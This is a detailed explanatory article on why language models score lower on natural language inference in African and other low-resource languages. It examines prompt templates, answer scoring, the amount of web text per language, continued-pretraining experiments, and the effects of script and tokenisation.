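Of the four models, GPT-4o-mini has the smallest accuracy gap between languages with template 4 and the largest with template 3. GPT-4-Turbo has the smallest with templates 1 and 2 and the largest with template 5. How the models rank on this gap therefore depends heavily on the template.

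Template 3, as Adelani and colleagues print it, describes the sentences as being "in English" even when they are in Hausa or Zulu. Ojo and colleagues print the same template with the name of the actual language filled in. The error doesn't seem to have hurt the four models above much, as all of them had their highest average across the African languages with template 3.

### How software reads the answer

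Adelani and colleagues scored open models by taking the label word that the model rated most probable. For closed models, such as OpenAI's, those probabilities weren't available, so the team wrote rules for finding a label in the written reply. Their comparisons between open and closed models therefore mix differences in scoring with differences in ability.

Their multiple-choice knowledge test, AfriMMLU, shows how much this can matter. GPT-4o-mini scored 39.4% in English with the template that begins "Analyze each question critically" and between 78.8% and 82.6% with the other four. LLaMa 3.1 70B, an open model, scored 73.4% with the same template, within about three points of its other results. GPT-4o-mini probably scored lower because it wrote an analysis in which the software couldn't find the chosen letter. LLaMa couldn't lose points that way because, for that model, the software only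 compared the probabilities of the options.

Two large gaps between prompt templates on AfriXNLI may have the same cause. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 69.3% in Xhosa with template 3 but 29.2% with template 2, and GPT-4-Turbo scored 62.0% in Amharic with template 3 but 24.7% with template 5. Both low scores are below chance, although the template 3 scores make clear that the models could process the sentences.

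Scoring by probability always produces a valid label, but the label may have little to do with the sentences. With template 4, the open model mT0-XXL-MT scored exactly 33.3% in 12 of the 16 African languages and 33.5% in the other four. With 600 pairs per language, random guessing would typically score about two points above or below 33.3%, so the model was almost certainly choosing the same label every time. With template 2, it reached 58.3% in Amharic and averaged 51.0% across the African languages, so the prompt caused the low scores, not an inability to read the languages.

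The prompt template can also reduce accuracy in English to about chance. Gemma 2 9B scored 70.7% in English with template 1 but only about 34% with templates 3 and 4. Its accuracy gap between languages was about 32 points with template 1. The gap was close to zero with templates 3 and 4 because the model did no better than chance with them in any language.

Solved examples can reverse some of this loss by showing a model what an answer looks like. When Adelani and colleagues put five in the prompt, Gemma 2 27B gained 13.2 points on AfriXNLI and LLaMa 3.1 70B gained 10.7, while GPT-4o didn't improve. On AfriMMLU, where the answer is just a letter, Gemma gained only 4.9 points from five examples. Open models therefore probably did poorly on zero-shot NLI partly because they had trouble with the answer format.

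The rule for handling unreadable replies can also create a pattern that looks like bias in the model. Dey and colleagues conclude that Llama 2 favours neutral in the South Asian languages. Its recall with the Hindi instruction translated from English seems to fit that conclusion, at 99.2% for neutral and below 1% for the other two labels, but its neutral precision was 100%, whereas a model that answered "neutral" to everything would score about 33%. Llama 2 apparently never gave that label to an entailment or a contradiction. In the results, almost every entailment is recorded as a contradiction and almost every contradiction as an entailment.

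The scoring is a more plausible explanation, because it is hard to see how a model could make that mistake so consistently. When a reply contained no valid label, Dey and colleagues assigned the pair an "inverse class", which would swap entailment and contradiction. Neutral has no opposite, so if the software left those pairs as neutral, it would have counted them as correct. Llama 2 could then score about 33% without ever giving a valid label.

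Llama 2 shows a similar pattern with the native speaker's Hindi instruction, so its 29-point gap between English and Hindi may mostly reflect a failure to follow an instruction written in Hindi.

### Instructions and labels in the target language

In *Better to Ask in English*, Dey and colleagues always gave the instruction in the same language as the premise and hypothesis. The higher English scores could therefore come from the instruction, the sentences or both. They didn't test whether English instructions help when the sentences are in another language, although the title suggests they do.

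The study does test how rewording an instruction within a language affects accuracy. A native speaker wrote one prompt in each of the four languages, and Google's translation software then translated each prompt into the other three. GPT-4's accuracy varied by no more than three points within Bangla, Hindi or Urdu, so these prompts affected it less than the AfriXNLI templates affected GPT-4o-mini. But the gap between English and Bangla was 11.7 points with the prompts translated from Urdu, the English one of which was clumsy, compared with 18.0 points with the native speakers' prompts, because English accuracy was 4.3 points lower and Bangla accuracy was two points higher.

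Gemini Pro was more sensitive to the prompt. It scored 49.8% in Urdu with the native speaker's instruction and 59.0% with one translated from Bangla. Its English score barely changed, so the gap between English and Urdu fell from 24 points to under 15. A native speaker's prompt is therefore not always the best one for a model.

Dey and colleagues kept the labels "entailment", "contradiction" and "neutral" in English in every prompt, so even with a Bangla prompt, the model had to connect Bangla sentences to English technical terms. Translating the labels would avoid mixing languages, but "entailment" is a specialist word and may not have a familiar equivalent.

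People are also sensitive to this kind of change. Li, Papay and Klinger (2025), in *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, made the same changes to the instructions they gave human annotators and language models for a set of text classification tasks. New label words or a new label format had an especially large effect on both. Typing errors and reversed label order affected the models more than the people. If different label words change people's judgements, translated labels may change the task itself, so some of the resulting difference in a model's score may not be a fault in the model.

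### What a fair comparison would need

In their main results, Adelani and colleagues use only the prompt that gave each model its highest average across the African languages. This is a sensible way to estimate how well a model can do in those languages, but it can understate how well the model can do in others. LLaMa 3.1 70B had its best African average, 38.0%, with template 2, and scored 50.7% in French with the same template. With template 3, it scored 65.2% in French, but its African average fell to 34.3%. The gap between French and the African average is 13 points with template 2 and 31 with template 3.

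Choosing the best prompt separately for each language avoids this problem. For GPT-4o, it raises the African average from 64.3% to 64.9% and leaves English at 89.2%, a gap of 24.3 points. For GPT-4o-mini, the gap is 31.1 points. Both are within a point of the gaps with template 3, which suggests that the template 3 gaps reflect a real difference in what the models can do with these sentences. The gaps with template 4 are much smaller mostly because that template works badly in English.

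Researchers should choose the prompt on separate data, such as AfriXNLI's development pairs, because the best of five test scores is partly luck. They should also try the same number of prompts on each model. Adelani and colleagues tried only one prompt on Anthropic's Claude Opus because of the cost, then listed its score beside the best of several for other models. Picking the best prompt can raise a score substantially. GPT-4-Turbo averaged 59.5% in African languages with its best prompt and 52.5% across all five.

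Testing every language with a single prompt is also reasonable, but it measures how a model performs when someone reuses one instruction everywhere, as a company might when it launches a product in many countries. Researchers who test this way should report the score for each prompt in each language.

Whichever design they use, researchers should score every model the same way and report how many replies in each language contained no valid label. They should count those replies as wrong or put them in a separate category, but never assign them a valid label. A confusion matrix for each language would then show whether a model had stopped using a label. Researchers should also apply the same rules to every model about reasoning before answering, including whether it may reason step by step in English.

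To find out whether English instructions help, researchers would need to test each set of sentences with both English and target-language instructions, keeping the label words the same. A separate test could change only the label words.

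## How closely do the gaps follow the amount of text a language has?

The usual explanation for the gaps is that models learn a language less well when they have less text in it. Adelani and colleagues point out that models do worst in the African languages with the least text on the web, and suggest that Swahili does well because it has so much.

The explanation has two parts. First, a model learns what a word means from the sentences it appears in, so it forms a poor representation of a word it has rarely seen. (A representation is the set of numbers a model uses internally to stand for a word or sentence.) In NLI, misreading one word, such as "not" or "may", can change the label. Second, models learn to compare statements mostly from English examples. To use that skill in Hausa, a model has to represent a Hausa sentence much as it represents an English sentence with the same meaning, and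 more Hausa text should make that more likely.

If the explanation is right, ranking languages by amount of text should give roughly the same order as ranking them by accuracy.

### A rank correlation for AfriXNLI

Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ (rho), measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 if the orders are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Ranks suit this comparison because the amounts of text are uneven. Swahili has 480 times as much text as Wolof, so it would dominate a calculation that used the raw amounts.

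The table uses GPT-4o's accuracy on AfriXNLI and the amounts of web text that Adelani and colleagues list from the MADLAD corpus. It leaves out Lingala because the Lingala items may be faulty. Amharic and Sesotho tie for third place in accuracy, so each has a rank of 3.5.

| Language | Web text (MB) | Text rank | Accuracy (%) | Accuracy rank | Difference (*d*) | *d*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
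| Swahili | 2,400 | 1 | 71.5 | 5 | −4 | 16 |
| Kinyarwanda | 749 | 2 | 68.0 | 10 | −8 | 64 |
| Hausa | 630 | 3 | 75.2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Amharic | 509 | 4 | 71.8 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Xhosa | 287 | 5 | 72.0 | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| Shona | 266 | 6 | 71.3 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Zulu | 257 | 7 | 67.5 | 11 | −4 | 16 |
| Igbo | 251 | 8 | 68.2 | 9 | −1 | 1 |
| Yoruba | 239 | 9 | 64.5 | 12 | −3 | 9 |
| Sesotho | 227 | 10 | 71.8 | 3.5 | 6.5 | 42.25 |
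| Oromo | 88 | 11 | 71.2 | 7 | 4 | 16 |
| Luganda | 48 | 12 | 69.8 | 8 | 4 | 16 |
| Ewe | 33 | 13 | 45.0 | 15 | −2 | 4 |
| Twi | 25 | 14 | 55.8 | 13 | 1 | 1 |
| Wolof | 5 | 15 | 52.7 | 14 | 1 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 199.5. With *n* languages, the formula is

ρ = 1 − (6 × sum of *d*²) ÷ (*n* × (*n*² − 1))

which gives 1 − 1,197 ÷ 3,360, or 0.64. Including Lingala raises ρ to 0.70, because Lingala comes last in accuracy and second to last in text. That is no reason to trust the higher figure, since faulty items would give Lingala a low score however much text it had.

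Ewe, Twi and Wolof are at the bottom of both rankings, and much of the correlation comes from them. Among the other twelve languages, ρ is only 0.32. If the two rankings of these twelve were unrelated, a correlation at least that far from zero would still occur about 30% of the time.

Accuracy also doesn't rise steadily with the amount of text. Swahili has 50 times as much text as Luganda, but GPT-4o scores only 1.7 points higher in Swahili. Luganda has about one and a half times as much text as Ewe, and GPT-4o scores 24.8 points higher in Luganda. Perhaps a model needs some minimum amount of text and gains little beyond it, but this is hard to check because so few of the languages have very little text.

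Other models' scores follow the amount of text somewhat more closely:

| Model | ρ, 15 languages | ρ, 12 languages with the most text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.74 | 0.49 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| AfroXLMR-76L | 0.77 | 0.55 |

All the correlations are positive, so there may well be a weak relation among the twelve languages too. But none reaches 0.59, roughly the level needed to rule out chance at the usual 5% standard with twelve languages. The results for the four models also come from the same test in the same languages, so they aren't independent confirmations.

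### Languages that don't fit

Kinyarwanda has the second-largest amount of text but ranks between ninth and eleventh in accuracy for all four models. Since these models come from different developers, the cause is more likely to be the language, the test items or the text count than one model's training data. Oromo, which ranks eleventh in text, ranks seventh in accuracy for GPT-4o but last for Gemma 2. Differences in the models' training are a more likely cause here, and GPT-4o may have learned from more Oromo text than MADLAD contains.

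Luganda is the clearest case of a language doing better than its amount of text would predict. GPT-4o scores 69.8% in Luganda, higher than in Yoruba or Zulu, which each have about five times as much text. Adelani and colleagues list Luganda among the lowest-performing languages, a description that fits their other two tests better. In both multiple-choice knowledge questions and school mathematics, GPT-4o's accuracy is lowest in Luganda and highest in Swahili among the twelve languages. One possible reason Luganda is an exception only in NLI is that many NLI pairs are about everyday matters and need less specialised vocabulary.

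### The 15 languages of XNLI

XNLI covers a wider range of resource levels. In *ChatGPT Beyond English*, Lai, Ngo and colleagues (2023) tested ChatGPT on XNLI's development pairs without showing it solved examples, and listed each language's share of Common Crawl. The scores below are from prompts with English instructions.

| Language | Share of Common Crawl (%) | Share rank | Accuracy (%) | Accuracy rank |
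|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 45.88 | 1 | 70.2 | 1 |
| Russian | 5.97 | 2 | 60.8 | 5 |
| German | 5.88 | 3 | 64.5 | 4 |
| Chinese | 4.87 | 4 | 58.2 | 7 |
| French | 4.73 | 5 | 64.8 | 3 |
| Spanish | 4.47 | 6 | 65.8 | 2 |
| Vietnamese | 1.03 | 7 | 55.4 | 10 |
| Turkish | 0.84 | 8 | 57.1 | 8 |
| Arabic | 0.67 | 9 | 55.3 | 11 |
| Greek | 0.59 | 10 | 55.9 | 9 |
| Thai | 0.41 | 11 | 44.7 | 14 |
| Bulgarian | 0.29 | 12 | 59.7 | 6 |
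| Hindi | 0.16 | 13 | 48.8 | 13 |
| Urdu | 0.03 | 14 | 43.7 | 15 |
| Swahili | 0.01 | 15 | 50.3 | 12 |

The squared rank differences add up to 108, so ρ is 0.81, or 0.76 without English. This is a closer match than on AfriXNLI. The main exception is Bulgarian, where ChatGPT scores higher than in Chinese even though Bulgarian's share of the web is about one-seventeenth the size of Chinese's. Swahili is another exception, since ChatGPT does better in it than in Thai, which has more than 50 times as much text.

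How strong the correlation is depends on the prompt. Lai and colleagues also tried instructions machine-translated into each language. In *Not All Languages Are Created Equal in LLMs*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2023) tested two OpenAI models on XNLI with a basic English prompt and a longer one with instructions to restate the sentences in English and work step by step. The table compares all these scores with the same Common Crawl shares.

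| Model | Prompt | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | English instructions | 0.81 |
| ChatGPT | Translated instructions | 0.61 |
| text-davinci-003 | Basic | 0.74 |
| text-davinci-003 | Restate in English first | 0.87 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | Basic | 0.45 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | Restate in English first | 0.74 |

For gpt-3.5-turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT, ρ is 0.45 with one prompt and 0.74 with the other, although the amount of text in each language is the same. With the basic prompt, the model scored lower in Chinese and Russian than in Greek and Bulgarian. With the translated instructions, it scored 5.6% in Hindi and 6.3% in Urdu, so far below chance that many of its replies probably contained no valid label. A correlation calculated from those scores partly reflects how well the model followed instructions.

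### The pattern on other tests

The broadest recent evidence comes from a study of grammar, *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (Chen and Jumelet, October 2026). It tested models on pairs of sentences that differ in one word ending, such as a verb ending that agrees with the subject in only one of the two. A model is correct if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. The study sorted 101 languages into four tiers by how much text they have in Common Crawl. The averages below are for the largest model in each of six families, before and after post-training, the stage that teaches a model to follow instructions.

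| Tokens in Common Crawl | Languages | Before post-training (%) | After post-training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 100 billion | 7 | 97.9 | 94.5 |
| 1 billion to 100 billion | 38 | 93.9 | 89.9 |
| 10 million to 1 billion | 20 | 83.2 | 79.0 |
| 10 million or fewer | 36 | 65.3 | 62.5 |

Accuracy rose with each tier in all six families, even for TinyAya, a model designed for low-resource languages. But the test measures grammar, not NLI, and a model can choose "the dogs bark" over "the dogs barks" without being able to infer what follows from either.

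Scores also vary widely among the languages in the lowest tier. Their standard deviation was about 20 points for each model, compared with one or two points in the highest tier, so it is hard to predict a language's score just from the fact that it has very little text.

Post-training adds to the gap in a way that the amount of web text doesn't explain. It lowered accuracy by about three or four points in every tier, which was 18% of the models' above-chance accuracy in the lowest tier but only 7% in the highest. Chen and Jumelet point out that post-training data are mostly in high-resource languages.

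Two other studies found correlations of similar strength. *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (2026) gave five models the same content and questions in different languages. Across 16 languages, answer quality fell less relative to English for languages in higher resource classes (ρ = −0.59). *ALEE* (2026) tested models that turn sentences into numerical representations, so its results bear more directly on the first part of the explanation. The models' accuracy in each language correlated with how much text that language has in CC-100, a corpus often used for training (ρ = 0.77 on one dataset and 0.73 on another).

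### Why the correlation is weak evidence of cause

The amount of web text in a language only approximates how much of it a model was trained on, and developers seldom publish their training mixtures. *A Survey on Multilingual Large Language Models* (2024) gives the language shares for GPT-3 but lists them as unknown for GPT-4. GPT-3's training data were 92.7% English, about twice the English share of Common Crawl in Lai and colleagues' figures. The data for mT5, a multilingual model from Google, were only 5.67% English, although they also came from Common Crawl. Developers can therefore change the balance a great deal, and two models that draw on the same web text may learn from very different amounts of Swahili.

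Even the ranking of languages by amount of web text depends on the corpus. Yu and colleagues collected text in African languages from several corpora and reported how many tokens each supplied. They took 16.5 million tokens of Wolof and 3.0 million of Ewe from the FineWeb2 corpus, but 1.8 million of Wolof and 15.4 million of Ewe from MADLAD. MADLAD also supplied more Kinyarwanda than Zulu or Igbo, while FineWeb2 supplied less Kinyarwanda than either. These counts don't measure quality, so repeated religious text or bad machine translation counts as much as the same amount of varied news and conversation.

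Languages with little text also tend to have fewer professional translators, weaker tools for checking translations and, in some cases, scripts that models handle less efficiently, all of which could affect accuracy. *Multilinguality Does not Make Sense* (2025) found, in tests about the senses of words, that the apparent benefit of training a model on many languages came from the amount of training data. Languages with similar syntax also tended to have more of that data, which made similarity look more important than it was. In NLI the reverse could happen, and some of the apparent effect of the amount of text could come from other factors that accompany it.

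High-resource languages can have large gaps too. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) reports a 17.6% loss for GPT-5 on a mathematics test in French compared with English. Some models lost more in French than in Swahili or Telugu. A shortage of text can hardly explain the loss in French, and the paper's full title points to translation errors and details of the evaluation instead.

Labelled data also matter. Lai and colleagues compared ChatGPT with a version of mT5 trained on English NLI pairs and their translations into each test language. On XNLI, mT5's largest gap was 9.5 points, in Urdu, where ChatGPT's was 26.5. Yet the rank correlation (ρ) between mT5's accuracy and the Common Crawl shares is still 0.62. Rank correlation measures only order, so it can be high even when the differences in accuracy are small.

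Finally, a correlation across 15 languages has only 15 data points, however many sentence pairs each language has. GPT-4o's correlation of 0.64 on AfriXNLI has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.1 to 0.9, and ChatGPT's correlation of 0.81 on XNLI has one of about 0.4 to 0.9. Even these intervals assume that the languages are a random sample, which they are not.

### Experiments that add text

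Training the same model on more text in a language is a better test of whether the amount of text causes the gap, because the language, its script and the test items stay the same.

The largest effects on AfriXNLI come from encoders. XLM-R-large was trained on text in 100 languages, including only five of the African languages in AfriXNLI. After training on English NLI pairs, its average accuracy in the African languages was about 49.6%. AfroXLMR-large is XLM-R-large with further training on text in 17 African languages, 11 of them in AfriXNLI. Adelani and colleagues found that it scored 11.8 points higher after the same English NLI training. AfroXLMR-76L, which had further training on 76 languages, including all those in AfriXNLI, scored 16.1 points higher than XLM-R-large. The comparison doesn't include a version of XLM-R trained for the same extra time on other languages, so some of the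 gain could come from longer training.

Yu and colleagues ran experiments that help separate these effects. They first tried several training mixtures on Gemma 3. Ordinary text alone raised the 4-billion-parameter model's AfriXNLI accuracy from 34.8% to 40.8%. Adding code, mathematics or translated material did not improve NLI accuracy further, although it helped in mathematics. As with the 12-billion-parameter model, the size of the gain depends on the testing software. The final mixture added 5.2 points with one package and 1.9 with the other.

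An experiment by Yu and colleagues with 50 African languages comes closer to a controlled test. They trained one version of Qwen 3.5 4B on text in 20 African languages, a second with five times as much code and mathematics, and a third that also had text in 30 more African languages. The table shows average accuracy in the tested languages that only the third version was trained on: Ewe, Lingala, Luganda, Twi and Wolof. The reading test covers only Lingala, Luganda and Wolof.

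| Version | AfriXNLI (%) | Knowledge (%) | Reading comprehension (%) | Intent classification (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 34.3 | 32.4 | 36.9 | 33.3 |
| 20 other African languages | 33.6 | 31.2 | 35.8 | 33.1 |
| More code and mathematics | 33.7 | 32.7 | 36.8 | 32.4 |
| 30 further languages, including these | 36.3 | 37.7 | 51.6 | 61.4 |

Accuracy in these languages rose only when the extra training included text in the languages themselves. Training on other material made almost no difference, which is good evidence that the added text caused the improvement. There were only 11 to 42 million tokens of this text per language, repeated five times. Accuracy rose least on NLI of the four tasks, though including Lingala may lower the average gain. If Lingala stayed at chance throughout, the other four languages gained about 3.2 points on average.

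To make the amounts of text more similar across languages, Yu and colleagues limited each language to about 1.07 billion training tokens and repeated the smaller collections up to five times. Before this training, Qwen 3 14B's average across all the AfroBench-Lite tasks they used was 27.7 points higher in Swahili than in Kinyarwanda, its weakest language of the eleven. Afterwards, the difference between Swahili and the weakest languages was 12 points. Some of Swahili's remaining lead probably comes from the model's original training, which already included Swahili. Oromo finished slightly ahead of Igbo, Kinyarwanda, Xhosa, Yoruba and Zulu, even though it had only 372 million tokens, including repeats, and they each had about a billion.

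Training on text in African languages added 12 to 16 points to the accuracy of encoders that had trained on about 400,000 English NLI pairs, but much less to that of most of the prompted models. The second part of the explanation may account for this difference. If learning a language mainly lets a model use skills it has in English, text in that language will help most when the model is already good at NLI in English. AfroXLMR-76L scores 88.2% in English, while Qwen 3 14B scored only 66.1% before it trained on African-language text, even with five solved examples. However, the models and the amounts of text differ too much to be sure that English ability explains the difference.

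## Do script and language family matter apart from resource level?

Script and grammar could explain part of the apparent effect of text volume. The experiments that best separate script from text volume suggest that script matters most when a model has trained on little or no text in that script. The evidence on language family and grammar is weaker because few studies separate them from script and resource level.

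### How tokenisers split different scripts

A tokeniser cuts each sentence into tokens before the model processes it. Developers usually build one by starting from single characters or bytes and repeatedly merging the pair that most often occurs together in a sample of text. If the sample is mostly English, common English words become single tokens, while words in other scripts stay in small pieces. Token fertility measures this splitting:

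fertility = number of tokens ÷ number of words

The sentence "Water is life" has three words in English, Hindi and Amharic. In the usual encoding, a Latin letter takes one byte, while a character in Devanagari (the script of Hindi) or Ethiopic (or Ge'ez, the script of Amharic) takes three. The token counts below are estimates from published averages.

| Language | Sentence | Bytes | Estimated tokens | Tokens per word |
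|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Water is life | 13 | 3 | 1.0 |
| Hindi | पानी जीवन है | 32 | 22 | 7.4 |
| Amharic | ውሃ ሕይወት ነው | 26 | 26 | 8.7 |

The English row uses an assumed value of one token per word. The Hindi row uses 7.36 tokens per word, the average that Husain, Dabre and colleagues (2024) measured for Llama 2's tokeniser in *RomanSetu*. The Amharic row is based on Tigrinya, a related language written in the same script. Li, Zhao and Scarton (2025) found in *It's All About In-Context Learning! Teaching Extremely Low-Resource Languages to LLMs* that the tokeniser of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model splits Tigrinya almost entirely into single bytes.

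Splitting words into many tokens (high fertility) could lower accuracy because the model has to build a word's meaning from fragments that also occur in many unrelated words. A different script also removes tokens that two languages might otherwise share, especially in names and loanwords. *Happiness is Sharing a Vocabulary* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the Korean word for Canada. Written in Latin letters as "kaenada", it shares the piece "ada" with the English name, but in Korean script it shares nothing.

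Training a tokeniser on more text in a language doesn't always lower that language's fertility, the average number of tokens per word. *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters* (2026) describes a tokeniser for English and Nepali that used about 4.4 tokens per Nepali word, a figure that stayed the same when the developers twice raised the share of Nepali in the sample. The cause was a rule, first used for GPT-2, that divides text into words before any merging begins. The rule allows only letters inside a word, and Devanagari vowel signs officially count as marks, so it split Nepali words at their vowel signs. GPT-4o's tokeniser uses a rule that avoids this.

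Higher fertility (more tokens per word) is associated with lower accuracy, but not equally in all models. In *The Token Tax*, Lundin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) regressed accuracy on fertility separately for each of ten models on each of five subjects in the AfriMMLU knowledge test. Accuracy fell as fertility rose in all 50 regressions, but only 12 results remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. In those 12, accuracy was 8 to 18.5 points lower for each extra token per word. Ten of the 12 came from four models with 35 billion parameters or fewer, and none came from GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Pro.

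These results provide little evidence about script, because 15 of the 16 African languages in the test use the Latin alphabet. Lundin and colleagues also point out that languages with less training text tend to have higher fertility, and they didn't separate the two effects.

### The same sentences in two scripts

Everyday Hindi and Urdu have nearly the same grammar and much of the same basic vocabulary, but Hindi is written in Devanagari and Urdu in a form of the Arabic script. Hindi scores higher than Urdu by 6.4 points for GPT-4 in Dey and colleagues' results, 5.1 points for ChatGPT in Lai and colleagues' and 6.3 points for Llama 3.1 8B in Kirtane and Huang's. However, Hindi also has about five times as much text in Common Crawl, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of script from that of resource level.

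Training new models gives much better control. Jung and colleagues trained 16 small encoders from scratch, using four sets of eight languages and four ways of writing the same text. They kept the original script in one version, converted the text to Latin letters in another, and used a phonetic alphabet in a third. For the fourth, they shifted every letter of the Latin version by a fixed number of places, which differed for each language. This cipher keeps the Latin characters but destroys any resemblance between words in different languages.

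They then trained each encoder further on NLI pairs in the test language. The table shows XNLI accuracy in languages absent from the encoder's original training text, and the columns describe the languages that were in that text.

| Form of the text | Similar languages, one script (%) | Similar, several scripts (%) | Dissimilar, one script (%) | Dissimilar, several scripts (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
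| Original script | 56.4 | 59.4 | 59.5 | 54.9 | 57.6 |
| Phonetic alphabet | 59.4 | 61.6 | 60.5 | 62.6 | 61.0 |
| Latin letters | 61.7 | 62.3 | 61.5 | 63.6 | 62.3 |
| Latin letters in cipher | 60.2 | 61.4 | 59.3 | 62.9 | 60.9 |

Writing the text in Latin letters raised accuracy by 4.7 points on average. The cipher raised it by 3.4, even though it removed all the shared names and loanwords, so most of the benefit seems to come from using characters the tokeniser can handle. These encoders replaced each unfamiliar character with an "unknown" token. Many current tokenisers split such characters into bytes instead, so the benefit may be smaller for large language models. For languages in the original training text, the form of writing made no statistically significant difference to NLI accuracy.

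Husain and colleagues ran a similar experiment on a large language model, Llama 2 7B. They trained one copy on about 500 million words each of Hindi, Marathi, Gujarati, Tamil and Malayalam in their native scripts, and another on the same text in Latin letters. They also trained both copies on English. They then fine-tuned each copy to follow instructions written in its own script. The table gives average F1 scores on IndicXNLI.

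| Stage | Solved examples in prompt | Native script (F1, %) | Latin letters (F1, %) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 2 | 1 | 17.0 | 27.2 |
| Original Llama 2 | 3 | 21.1 | 31.2 |
| After training on Indian-language text | 1 | 18.7 | 36.8 |
| After training on Indian-language text | 3 | 35.8 | 37.3 |
| After instruction tuning | 0 | 42.3 | 38.4 |

Latin letters score higher in the first four rows, but those scores are poor evidence of better understanding. If these are macro-F1 scores, the original model's 17.0% in native script suggests that it gave almost every example the same label, and its scores in Latin letters are still below random guessing. After instruction tuning, when the scores for both scripts are above that level, native script is ahead by 3.9 points, even though Llama 2's tokeniser uses at least twice as many tokens for it. The advantage depends on the task, since Latin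 letters did better after tuning on a test about causes and effects.

With newer models, converting text to Latin letters more often lowers accuracy. *Script Gap* (2025) tested five models on the same health messages in native script and Latin letters, and F1 scores averaged 5.4 points lower in Latin letters. In *VakyArth* (2026), a test of implied meaning in Hindi, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam, accuracy was 76.5% in native script and 70.6% in Latin letters. The largest drop was 23 points, for Qwen3-32B in Malayalam. Command-A showed no difference in Hindi, and Qwen3-32B did slightly better with Latin letters in Punjabi.

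Because tokenisers have changed, a Latin spelling no longer guarantees fewer tokens. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports an average of about 2.2 tokens per word for eight Indian languages in native script, and 1.84 times as many in Latin letters. Tamil takes 2.3 tokens per word in native script and 6.0 in Latin letters, whereas with Llama 2's tokeniser it took 12.1 and 4.9.

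Converting text to Latin script can also erase distinctions that decide an NLI label. Casual Latin spelling often ignores vowel length in Hindi, so कम ("less") and काम ("work") can both become "kam". Reversible schemes keep these distinctions, but their spellings look less like what people type. Husain and colleagues chose a scheme that imitates casual spelling, partly because it needed 2.98 tokens per Hindi word instead of 3.98.

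Transliteration is therefore most likely to help when a model's tokeniser and training text barely cover the native script, and more likely to hurt when the model has learned that script well but has seen few Latin spellings of the language.

Studies of models' internal activity disagree about how separately models process the same language in two scripts. *RomanLens* (2025) found that representations of a concept had almost the same effect on a model's translations whether they came from text in native script or in Latin letters. But *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) found that the two forms activate largely separate sets of units. This was true even in Russian, where models translated both forms about equally well, so separate units don't necessarily mean lower accuracy.

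### Amharic on AfriXNLI

Amharic is the only African language in AfriXNLI with a non-Latin script, and few other languages use that script, Ethiopic. If a non-Latin script always caused a large loss, Amharic should do badly. The table compares it with Hausa and Kinyarwanda, which use Latin letters and have somewhat more web text. Hausa, like Amharic, belongs to the broad Afro-Asiatic family. All the scores come from Adelani and colleagues.

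| Model | Amharic (%) | Hausa (%) | Kinyarwanda (%) | Amharic's rank among 16 African languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.8 | 75.2 | 68.0 | 3rd (tied) |
| Aya-101 | 64.2 | 57.0 | 54.3 | 1st |
| AfroXLMR-76L | 78.5 | 73.3 | 65.8 | 1st |
| Gemma 2 27B | 47.0 | 49.7 | 40.5 | 4th |
| LLaMa 3.1 70B | 43.2 | 42.8 | 36.5 | 2nd |

All five models score higher in Amharic than in Kinyarwanda, and three of them score higher in Amharic than in Hausa. Aya-101's Amharic score is only 2.8 points below its English score and is 4.5 points above its French score. Aya-101 and AfroXLMR-76L were both trained on many languages, so they could have learned the Amharic script during training.

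These results rule out a large penalty for every non-Latin script, but not a smaller one. Amharic might have scored even higher in Latin letters, and nobody has published AfriXNLI scores for such a version. Amharic is also only one language, and it ranks fourth in amount of text, close to its rank on AfriXNLI.

Models do less well in Amharic on some knowledge tests. On AfriMMLU, Amharic ranks 12th of 16 for GPT-4o and ninth for Gemma 2 27B, although it ties for fourth for LLaMa 3.1 70B. One possible reason is that the models learned some facts from text in another script. *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts* (2026) found that models were more likely to recall a fact when the question was in the same script as the source of the fact. Once the analysis accounted for script, a shared language family made no significant difference. This kind of failure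 should matter less in NLI, because an NLI pair contains most of the information a model needs.

### Latin script in fact-checking

A 2025 fact-checking study suggests that script does matter apart from resource level. In *Cross-Lingual Fact Verification*, Shcharbakova, Anikina and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral Nemo 12B on X-Fact, a collection of claims in 25 languages from fact-checking websites. The models generally did best on languages in Latin script, but their performance showed no clear pattern by resource level. For example, they did better on Polish and Indonesian than on German and Spanish.

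The task differs from NLI in ways that make a script effect hard to isolate. Models chose among seven labels, such as "mostly true" and "partly true/misleading", and macro-F1 did not exceed about 31% for any language in the main test. The claims and the mix of labels also differed between languages, so some languages may have had easier claims.

Some errors came from answers in the wrong form. After further training on the task, Mistral Nemo still failed to give a valid English label for 767 (20%) of the claims in the main test. At least 584 of these were in Arabic, Tamil, Georgian or Hindi, often because the model replied in the language of the claim. Qwen 2.5 failed on only two claims in the same test. Shcharbakova and colleagues therefore found a real difference in how well these models perform the whole task, but that difference doesn't measure how well they understand each script.

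### Family, word order and word structure

A language's grammar could matter because models learn so much from English. English usually puts the verb between the subject and the object, and its words change form relatively little. What a model learns from English might transfer less well to a language that puts the verb last or expresses much of a sentence in one word.

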